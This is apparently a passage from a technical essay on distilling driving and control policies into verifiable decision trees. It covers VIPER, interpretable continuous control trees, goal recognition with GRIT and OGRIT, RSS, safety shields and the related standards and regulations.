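The best-known work on distilling a network into a verifiable tree concerns control rather than prediction. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, present an algorithm called VIPER. It starts with a neural network that has learned to play a game and trains a tree to choose the same actions:

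1. The network plays several games, and VIPER records each situation and the action the network chose.
2. CART trains a tree on these examples.
3. The tree plays. Its mistakes lead to situations the network would have avoided, so VIPER records what the network would have done in them and adds these examples to the data.
4. VIPER trains a new tree on all the data and repeats the last two steps. At the end it keeps the tree that performs best.

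The first three steps largely follow an older method called DAGGER. VIPER's main addition is to choose examples according to how much a mistake would cost. Let $V(s)$ be the total reward the network expects from situation *s*, and $Q(s,a)$ the total it expects if it takes action *a* first. The weight of an example is

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

In Pong, a player moves a paddle to hit a ball. When the ball is moving away, every action may lead to an expected score of 10, so the weight is 0. When the ball is about to pass the paddle, the best action may still lead to 10 but the worst to 9, so the weight is 1. With these weights, the tree uses its tests for moments when the choice of action affects the score. On the Atari version of Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes that won every point. DAGGER needed 7,967 nodes to do as well.

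Bastani and colleagues checked how far the inputs to the Atari tree could change without altering its action. The check took under 2.9 seconds for each of five situations. Reluplex, a solver for neural networks, took 12 to 649 seconds for four of the same situations on a comparable network, and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

They also tried to prove that a 31-node tree never loses a simplified version of Pong. Z3 found a counterexample in which the ball starts near the edge of the screen and the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it. The original network did not have this fault, so distillation had introduced it. Either adding one test at the top of the tree or making the paddle slightly longer fixed the problem, and Z3 then proved in under 5 seconds that the tree never loses.

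A third tree, with three nodes, balanced a pole on a moving cart. Using a linear approximation of how the cart and pole move, Z3 proved that the pole stays up for the first ten steps. The trees get much larger on harder tasks. For a simulated running robot called half-cheetah, the tree had 9,757 nodes and still scored 4% lower than the network.

Goal recognition could benefit from VIPER's weighting but would not need its repeated games, because the recorded drivers do not react to the predictions. An engineer could give more weight to situations where missing a left turn would endanger the ego vehicle. These weights should affect only which tests the tree contains. If they also changed the leaf counts, the leaf values would no longer be the rescaled likelihood ratios that Bayes' rule needs.

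### Trees that learn like networks

Gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks, differs from CART in that it adjusts all of a model's parameters together in small steps. It cannot be applied directly to a tree because a tiny change to a threshold usually changes no outputs, so the gradient is zero and gives no direction for adjusting the threshold.

One solution is a *soft* tree, in which each node sends an input partly down both branches. The share that goes down one branch is a smooth function of a weighted sum of all the features. Hardening the tree after training keeps only the most heavily weighted feature at each node and replaces the smooth function with a threshold. The hardened tree may behave very differently from the soft one. On a simulated lane-keeping task, one soft tree scored 464.7 before hardening and −43,526 afterwards.

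*Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving* (Paleja, Niu et al., 2022) avoids this problem with interpretable continuous control trees (ICCTs). An ICCT uses hard tests on single features throughout training, and the algorithm treats them as soft only when calculating how to adjust the parameters. The same tree is therefore used in training and in driving.

Each leaf of an ICCT can hold a small formula, such as one that computes an acceleration from two features, instead of a fixed number. The table shows average scores on four simulated driving tasks, with the number of parameters in brackets. The plain trees have fixed numbers in their leaves and were trained with DAGGER to imitate the largest network.

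| Task | Plain tree | ICCT, two features per leaf | Best neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping in a curving lane | 395.2 (46) | 458.5 (125) | 478.2 (69,377) |
| Smoothing traffic on a one-lane ring | 121.5 (46) | 121.9 (125) | 121.8 (151) |
| Smoothing traffic on a multi-lane ring | 1,249.4 (122) | 1,280.4 (205) | 1,239.5 (3,266) |
| Smoothing traffic on a figure-of-eight track | 1,113.8 (46) | 1,088.6 (125) | 1,104.3 (73,473) |

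On the multi-lane ring, the ICCT outperformed the best network by about 3%, and that network had 16 times as many parameters. The paper's main claim is that ICCTs outperform networks by up to 33% with 300 to 600 times fewer parameters, but the 33% compares the ICCT on this task with the average of three networks, two of which did badly. The plain trees roughly matched or beat the best network on three of the four tasks, so the formulas in the leaves made a large difference only in lane keeping.

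*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (Paleja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) extends the tests to simulations of two American highways, the I-94 and the I-280. On the I-94, an ICCT with four leaves and 49 parameters had the highest average score and no collisions, hard braking or unsafe lane changes in ten test drives. The other four ICCTs made between 7 and 30 unsafe lane changes. A network of similar size to the best tree scored almost as high but made 13 unsafe lane changes, so the average score can be a poor measure of safety. Ten drives are too few to establish that the best tree is safe.

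Formulas in the leaves make proofs only slightly harder. Suppose a leaf covers speeds from 5 to 10 metres per second and gaps from 10 to 20 metres, and sets the acceleration to 0.1 times the gap minus 0.2 times the speed. The acceleration is highest at the largest gap and lowest speed, where it is 1, and lowest at the smallest gap and highest speed, where it is −1. Checking these two points is therefore enough to bound the acceleration everywhere in the leaf. Paleja and colleagues show that the time needed to check robustness grows no faster than for an ordinary tree.

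Formulas in a tree's leaves require readers to do more arithmetic, but in a 34-person study, participants worked out the output of an interpretable continuous control tree (ICCT) faster and more accurately than a neural network's. In goal recognition, such formulas could make a likelihood change gradually within a leaf instead of jumping at thresholds. If the formulas were linear, checking that a probability never falls below a minimum would still need only linear arithmetic.

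### Searching for the best tree

Another way to find good tests that CART's greedy search misses is to look for an *optimal* tree, the best one of a given size. This requires comparing whole trees instead of single tests. A full tree of depth 2 has three tests, so 100 candidate tests give a million possible trees. There are 10^14 at depth 3 and 10^254 at depth 7, GRIT's maximum. Programs that find optimal trees rule out large groups of trees at once, but the work still grows very quickly with depth. OGRIT's one-step look-ahead goes beyond single tests but does not compare whole trees.

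Optimal trees seem to be no harder to verify or read than CART's, since they have the same form and can be smaller for the same accuracy. Neither the GRIT nor the OGRIT paper tests them, so it is unclear how much accuracy is lost by using a greedy search. If most of the LSTM's accuracy advantage comes from using history, a better search over the same features can close only part of the gap.

### Tests on more than one feature

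Some patterns are hard to express when each test uses only one feature. For example, a driver may start braking for a turn about three seconds before reaching it, which is 15 metres away at 5 metres per second and 45 metres away at 15 metres per second. An ordinary tree has to approximate this sloping boundary in steps, using separate tests of speed and distance. A tree that can test a weighted sum of features only needs to test whether the distance is less than three times the speed.

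The solver can still handle such tests because they are linear. But the leaves are no longer boxes, which rules out some of the faster methods, such as Chen and colleagues' clique method.

An engineer could instead add a feature for the time to the junction. "Less than three seconds from the junction" is easy to understand, and the leaves would be boxes again. However, the new feature multiplied by speed equals distance, and a formula that multiplies two variables is much harder for a solver to handle. Leaving the formula out is safe but may produce counterexamples that could never occur.

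The ICCT experiments suggest that more complex tests at the nodes are not always worthwhile. Each node of the soft trees tested a weighted sum of every feature, while each node of the ICCTs tested only one feature. When both had full formulas in their leaves, their average scores on the four driving tasks differed by less than 2%.

### Building a rule into the tree

*Monotonic* constraints guarantee that a tree's output moves in only one direction as a feature increases. A useful constraint for GRIT would be that turning further left never raises the likelihood of going straight on. The printed Heckstrasse tree appears to violate this constraint.

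A training algorithm can enforce this rule as the tree grows. When it evaluates a split on the angle, it rejects any threshold that gives the cars angled further left a higher value. After choosing a threshold, it keeps all later leaves on the side angled further left at or below the midpoint between the two groups' values, and all leaves on the other side at or above it. Two cars that differ only in angle follow the same path until a test on the angle separates them, and the midpoint then keeps their values in the right order. The rule therefore holds for every input, and no solver is needed to prove it.

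The effect on accuracy depends on how the tree satisfies the rule. The tree gives sharply angled cars a likelihood of 0.291. Lowering this to 0.04874, the value for the stationary car in the counterexample, would satisfy the rule, but that value is probably too low for fast cars. Splitting the sharply angled cars by speed would be better, because only the slow ones would then need such a low value.

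A correct rule can even raise accuracy when data are scarce, because it stops the tree from learning chance patterns that contradict the rule. But a rule that is slightly wrong, or that applies to too many features, can lower accuracy, as it did in Kumar's earthquake models.

### Combining many trees

Averaging many trees usually raises accuracy because their errors partly cancel out. The resulting ensemble is also the hardest of the options to verify and to read, for the reasons given in earlier sections. A developer could distil the ensemble into a single tree and verify that instead, but would lose some of the accuracy gained.

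### Does readability have to cost accuracy?

Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) that there is often no trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. She wrote that simple models frequently perform about as well as complex ones on well-structured data with meaningful features. She also argued that, because of the Rashomon effect described earlier, at least one of the accurate models for a dataset is likely to be simple. People who understand a model can also see what is wrong with it and improve the data or the features.

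The driving results partly support her. GRIT matched the LSTM at two of the four sites, and small trees were competitive on most of the ICCT tasks. The inputs in all these tests were quantities such as speeds, distances and positions. The LSTM was more accurate at the other two sites, which is evidence against small trees as they are. It is less clearly evidence against interpretable models in general, because nobody in these studies gave the trees a full set of readable features describing a vehicle's history.

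The case for a trade-off is much stronger when a model has to work from raw sensor data. A single pixel of a camera image carries almost no information by itself, and the same car produces entirely different pixel values when it moves slightly or the light changes. A tree that tested pixels one at a time would need an enormous number of tests. VIPER's Atari tree avoided this problem because, although its teacher learned from images, the tree received seven numbers extracted from them, such as the position and speed of the ball. Bastani and colleagues consider this reasonable for safety-critical systems, partly because most proofs need such a description of the world anyway.

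A self-driving car with separate modules already has such a description in its perception system's list of objects. However, a neural network produces that list from images, so a readable predictor makes only part of the car readable. The list can also omit useful evidence. A flashing indicator is an obvious sign that a driver means to turn, but neither GRIT nor OGRIT has a feature for it. Adding one would be easy if the perception system reported indicators. It is harder to add features for signs that no engineer has thought of, but a network trained on images could learn to use them.

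## What a proof about the predictor says about the car

A better tree does not by itself make a car safer, because the car's safety also depends on the software that supplies the tree's inputs and the planner that acts on its output. A proof about the tree does not cover either of these.

It has been proved that, at Heckstrasse, GRIT gives going straight on a probability above 0.2 for every car from the west in the straight-on lane. Suppose there were a driveway on the main road just past the junction, and the ego vehicle were waiting to pull out of it. A car approaching from the west in that lane would pass the driveway if it went straight on, but not if it turned left.

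### From the sensors to the trees

The ego vehicle first has to detect the approaching car, since GRIT makes no prediction for a car that perception misses. It then has to place the car in the correct lane. If the lanes are 3.5 metres wide, a sideways error of just over 1.75 metres puts the estimated position of a centred car in the neighbouring lane. GRIT would then treat the car as being in the left-turn lane, where GRIT always ranks the left turn first, and the floor would not apply.

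Errors in speed or angle matter less here because Z3 proved the floor for every speed and angle. The floor still holds when either value is wrong, provided both trees receive the same wrong value.

The map also has to be right. Suppose roadworks allow drivers to go straight on from the left-turn lane, but the map still shows the old layout. GRIT would treat this lane as wrong for going straight on and give that goal a low probability. OGRIT relies on its map even for places hidden from the ego vehicle's sensors, so the vehicle cannot detect a map error there before using the map.

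### When the true goal is not on the list

GRIT and OGRIT both assume that the list of possible goals includes the true one. Suppose there is a filling station before a junction, but the list contains only going straight on and turning left. A driver slows down sharply well before the junction. Suppose also that 30% of drivers heading for the filling station slow down like this, compared with 0.2% of those going straight on and 0.1% of those turning left.

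| Goal | Prior | Strict likelihood | Probability with the full list | Probability with the filling station missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | 0.49 | 0.002 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| Left | 0.49 | 0.001 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Filling station | 0.02 | 0.300 | 0.80 | – |

The last column still adds up to 1, so the planner receives 0.67 and 0.33, the same numbers it might receive for an ordinary driver who has given little sign of turning. Any property proved about these probabilities still holds, but it does not help the planner.

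OGRIT has at least one such gap. GRIT had a goal type for U-turns, but OGRIT's seven types do not include one, so OGRIT cannot list the goal of a driver making a U-turn at a crossroads. GRIT's accuracy tests could not reveal this kind of failure, because Brewitt and colleagues discarded every vehicle that reached none of the marked goals.

*Verifiable Goal Recognition for Autonomous Driving with Occlusions* suggests an "unknown" goal as a remedy when every likelihood is low. That would not work here, because perfect trees would output 0.67 and 0.33. The strict likelihoods, 0.002 and 0.001, are a better signal, but it is hard to choose a cut-off for them because low values are normal. In a tree with 128 leaves, the average leaf holds less than 1% of the drivers heading for any given goal.

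A developer could instead add a catch-all goal with a small prior and a fixed strict likelihood. With a prior of 0.02 and a likelihood of 0.05, the catch-all would get a probability of 0.40 in the example. For a more typical driver, with likelihoods of 0.4 for going straight on and 0.05 for turning left, the catch-all's probability would be less than 0.005.

The floor would then need a new proof, because the catch-all takes probability away from the other goals. At Heckstrasse, a catch-all probability of 0.7% would lower the 0.2014 in Z3's counterexample to 0.2. The planner would also need a rule for what to do when the goal is unknown.

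### From the trees to the brakes

Z3 works with exact numbers, but a car's computer rounds them. For example, single-precision arithmetic stores a threshold of 0.05 as about 0.0500000007. An angle of 0.0500000003 radians is above 0.05, so the tree in Z3's formulas takes the branch for larger angles. In single precision, the angle and the threshold round to the same number, so the program takes the other branch.

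This error cannot break a property that holds for every angle, as long as both trees use the same rounded value, because the program treats the car as if its angle were slightly smaller. Mistakes in copying the model are more dangerous. If an engineer rounded GRIT's priors at Heckstrasse to 0.8 and 0.2, the probability of going straight on in Z3's counterexample would fall from 0.2014 to 0.17, below the proved lower bound. The engineer could catch such mistakes by running the car's code on one input for each possible pair of leaves.

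The floor's usefulness then depends on how the planner uses the probability. The table shows what three planners would do at the driveway when the probability of going straight on is 0.2014.

| Planner's rule | Decision | Does the floor guarantee that it waits? |
|---|---|---|
| Wait if a goal that crosses the ego vehicle's path has a probability above 0.1 | Waits | Yes |
| Wait if such a goal has a probability above 0.25 | Pulls out | No |
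| Plan only for the most probable goal | Pulls out | No |

A planner could also pull out only if the probability of going straight on, multiplied by the penalty for a collision, is less than the penalty for waiting. With a floor of 0.2 on that probability, it always waits if the collision penalty is at least five times the waiting penalty. Any sensible planner would use a far higher ratio.

However, this guarantee makes the prediction useless for the decision. A planner with a threshold of 0.1 waits for every car in the straight-on lane whatever the trees output, so a rule to wait for any car in that lane would have the same effect. A more useful property would require a high minimum probability for most cars but allow a lower one when there is strong evidence of a left turn, such as a slow car close to the junction and clearly angled left. The planner could then pull out in some cases, which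 the property would specify.

Ghalan and colleagues connected their proof about a steering network to the movement of the car. At speed *v*, a constant steering error Δδ moves a car with wheelbase *L* sideways over *T* seconds by about

$$y = \frac{v^2T^2}{2L}\,\Delta\delta$$

Setting *y* to the spare room in the lane and solving for Δδ gives the steering limit described earlier. The formula explicitly assumes a constant speed and small steering angles, and other engineers can test these assumptions. The GRIT and OGRIT papers have no equivalent formula connecting a goal probability to the distance between two cars.

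### Safety without trusting the prediction

Another approach is to plan for everything the other driver could reasonably do. A wrong prediction may then make the ride slower or less comfortable, but it should not cause a crash.

The 2017 paper by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua that Brewitt and colleagues cite introduced the best-known version, *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS). It defines safe distances with formulas. For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum gap is

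$$d = v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}$$

or zero if the result is negative. Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes that the front car brakes as hard as $b_{\max}$. Meanwhile, the rear car accelerates at up to *a* until it responds and then brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder.

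Suppose both cars travel at 14 metres per second, about 50 km/h. With a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, and braking of 4 for the rear car and 8 for the front car, the gap is 7 + 0.25 + 28.1 − 12.25, or about 23 metres. The rear car does not need to predict whether the front car will brake.

RSS still depends on assumptions about other drivers. If the front car hits a wall, it slows down much faster than 8 metres per second squared, so a gap of 23 metres may be too small. RSS also aims to ensure that the car does not cause a crash, which is a weaker guarantee than never being in one. Its junction rules include right of way, but a car with priority must still avoid a collision if it can do so without causing another.

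*Reachable sets* apply the same idea to positions. The ego vehicle calculates every place another car could be at a future moment, given limits on how hard it can accelerate, brake and steer, and chooses a path that avoids all of them. For a car at 14 metres per second that can accelerate at 3 metres per second squared and brake at 8, the set after two seconds runs from 12 to 34 metres ahead. This method needs no list of goals, so the set would include the car slowing down for the filling station in the earlier example.

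Reachable sets and RSS remove the dependence on the predictor, but both still need perception to detect the other car and measure its position and speed correctly.

### A highway shield explained by trees

A *shield* is a program that blocks unsafe actions before the car takes them. Engineers usually compute it from a *world model*, a mathematical description of the possible situations, the available actions and what may happen after each action. The result is typically a large, hard-to-read table of the actions permitted in each situation.

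*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses decision trees to explain such tables. Its method calculates an action's risk as the probability that the car will later break a safety rule, assuming it takes the safest available action at every later step. An action is safe if its risk is no higher than a chosen limit. A situation is "safe" if every action is safe, "critical" if only some are, "dangerous" if none are, and "unsafe" if the car has already broken the rule. In dangerous situations, the shield permits only the least risky action.

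One tree sorts situations into these four categories. When a situation is critical or dangerous, a second tree shows which actions the shield permits. In their introductory example, an object is four metres ahead of the car. The first tree classes the situation as critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres, and the second shows that only braking is safe because the distance is below 5 metres. If someone asks why the car may not keep its speed, a diagram of possible futures shows that doing so would bring it two metres closer, where even braking could not prevent a collision.

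Rieder and colleagues tested the method in a highway simulator. The shield had to keep a distance of 20 metres from other vehicles, with no risk allowed. The table gives the number of entries in each shield and the number of nodes in the trees that represent it.

| Road | Ego vehicle's speed | Shield entries | Nodes in one tree for the whole shield | Nodes in the category tree | Average nodes in an action tree |
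|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes | Fixed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes | Variable | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes | Fixed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes | Variable | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |

In the hardest case, a person reads one tree with 57 nodes and another with about 45, instead of one tree with 555. Rieder and colleagues measure explainability by tree size and have not yet tested the explanations with users.

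GRIT's trees generalise from recorded traffic, whereas the shield's rules come from a safety calculation. The category tree reproduces the results of that calculation exactly for every situation in the world model, so it adds no prediction errors of its own.

The guarantee still depends on the quality of the world model and the safety rule. In the two-lane example, the rule requires a gap of 20 metres, which the ego vehicle covers in 0.7 to 1 second at its speeds of 20 to 29 metres per second. With the numbers used above for RSS, two cars travelling at 25 metres per second would need a gap of about 58 metres. A shield could therefore enforce the 20-metre rule perfectly and still not leave enough room for an emergency stop.

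### The cost of caution

The main objection to worst-case planning is that it can stop a car from making progress. After four seconds, the reachable set in the earlier example runs from 12 to 80 metres ahead. In busy traffic, the sets for several cars may cover every available path. Researchers call this the *freezing robot problem*.

Waiting times at the driveway show how quickly the cost can grow. Suppose cars pass at random at an average rate of λ per second, and the ego vehicle needs a gap of *T* seconds before it pulls out. The average wait is

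$$W = \frac{e^{\lambda T}-\lambda T-1}{\lambda}$$

| Passing cars per hour | Wait for a 6-second gap | Wait for a 15-second gap |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 4 seconds | 52 seconds |
| 1,200 | 13 seconds | 7 minutes |

A seven-minute wait blocks the driveway and may tempt drivers behind to take risks. If half of the 1,200 cars turn left at the junction and the ego vehicle recognises them early enough, it needs a gap only in the other 600, and the average wait for a 15-second gap falls to 52 seconds.

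But the ego vehicle's safety then depends on recognising the left turns correctly. One compromise is to use the prediction only while the ego vehicle can still stop before entering the road. For example, it could edge forward when a left turn seems likely, but enter only once the other car has begun to turn or is far enough away. RSS or a shield would determine when it is safe to enter, and the prediction would mainly save time.

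With this design, proving properties of the predictor matters less for preventing collisions. It could still help avoid unnecessary braking, and it matters more if the worst-case limits are relaxed to keep traffic moving.

### What trees can add to a safety case

Developers increasingly have to present a *safety case*, which the law firm Sidley describes as a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the car is free from unreasonable risk. A proof about a predictor can support one claim in the safety case. That claim might be that the ego vehicle at the driveway never pulls out in front of a car from the straight-on lane.

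| What has to be true | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| Perception detects the car and places it in the correct lane | Error rates measured at the site |
| The map shows the current lanes and exits | Regular surveys and reports of roadworks |
| The list of goals is complete enough | A count of vehicles that reached no listed goal |
| The probability of going straight on stays above 0.2 | Z3's proof |
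| The car's code matches the formulas | Tests on every possible pair of leaves |
| The planner waits when the probability is above 0.1 | A test or proof of the planner's rule |

Only the fourth row uses the proof about the trees. The first row is probably the hardest to establish. Suppose the perception system puts one car in 10,000 in the wrong lane, and in half of those cases GRIT assigns a probability below 0.1 to the car going straight on. The ego vehicle would then wrongly decide to pull out for one car in 20,000, even though the proof is correct.

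Readable trees can also help engineers after the proof is finished. Kuznietsov and colleagues list debugging, monitoring and auditing among the uses of explainable AI, and say it could help establish liability after an accident. An engineer can debug a tree by repairing a single faulty leaf, whereas a neural network's error is usually spread over many parameters, so there may be no equivalent small repair.

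A car can monitor its predictor by recording how often cases reach each leaf. If a leaf held 2% of the training examples, about 20 of the next 1,000 independent cases should reach it. If 150 do, the traffic has changed or a sensor is faulty. A few seconds after a prediction, the car can often detect which exit the other driver took, so a company could also check each leaf's predictions against what drivers do.

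After a crash, investigators could use the recorded features to reconstruct the path through each tree. They could also check how many different vehicles supplied the examples in each leaf they reach, because a leaf whose examples all come from one waiting car has little support for its confidence. Investigators can also rerun a neural network if they have its inputs and the correct software version, but the result would be harder to explain.

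### What standards and laws require

None of the main standards or laws appears to require a predictor to be interpretable or formally proved.

ISO 26262 is the main standard for malfunctions in a car's electrical and electronic systems. It recommends formal verification, among other methods, for the most safety-critical software, but does not require it. Ghalan and colleagues say that the standard suits components whose possible failures engineers can list, and that it needs adapting for machine learning. A tree fits the standard better than a large network does, because engineers can at least list every output the tree can produce.

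ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, so it is more relevant to a wrong prediction. According to Kuznietsov and colleagues, the standard requires a measurable acceptance criterion or validation target for each hazard, but does not define these criteria for AI. A lower bound on a goal's probability does not meet such a target by itself, because the target concerns the risk from the whole system. A developer would have to combine the bound with error rates for the steps the proof does not cover.

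Two other documents deal more directly with automated driving and AI. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI components in road vehicles. It was unfinished when Kuznietsov and colleagues wrote their review and came out in December 2024. UL 4600 covers whole autonomous products and is built around the safety case. It does not prescribe a technology, so a developer could use a proved tree as evidence, or a neural network with other evidence.

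On 24 June 2026, a UN forum approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. They must also monitor its performance on the road and fit a device that records safety-relevant data.

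The package includes a regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale and a technical regulation for wider use. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the proposal for the technical regulation requires a safety case and validation through simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. A manufacturer could presumably include a formal proof in the safety case, but proof is not one of the three validation methods. Siddartha Khastgir, quoted in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), calls the approach "technology neutral".

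The approval regulation is not yet in force. WAM expected it to take effect within about a month, but under a United Nations notice (2026), countries have six months to object to the draft the UN received on 28 July. This fits the January 2027 date in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

Future UN rules on AI in vehicles may also focus on how companies work. A Dutch proposal for a meeting in October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would regulate AI through organisational processes for data, development, testing and monitoring instead of technical requirements. It aims to avoid special test procedures for each AI product and new approvals for each model update. Under such rules, a company would benefit from being able to recheck a tree within seconds of retraining, but would not be legally required to do so.

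The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, leaves most requirements for AI in approved vehicles to separate vehicle legislation. When the European Commission writes new rules under that legislation, it must take into account the act's requirements for high-risk systems. One of these is that a system should be transparent enough for the people or organisations using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. This transparency requirement could influence future vehicle rules, but it does not require a readable model, and the act does not require formal proof.

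Brewitt and colleagues suggested in 2021 that regulators might extend a "right to an explanation" to self-driving cars. The AI Act contains such a right, but it applies to a separate list of uses, such as decisions about jobs and credit, so it would not entitle a passenger to an explanation of why a car predicted a left turn.

### Use in cars on the road

Neither the GRIT paper nor the OGRIT paper reports a test in a moving car. One of GRIT's authors was also affiliated with Five AI, a British self-driving company, but the paper does not mention any plan to use GRIT in the company's vehicles.

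No car on public roads is known to use a formally verified tree to predict other drivers' goals. Waymo's public descriptions of its system refer to large neural networks, as does Nebot and Berrio Perez's account of Tesla's. But companies publish few details of their prediction software, so a company could be using small trees for a limited task, such as checking a neural network's output, without saying so.
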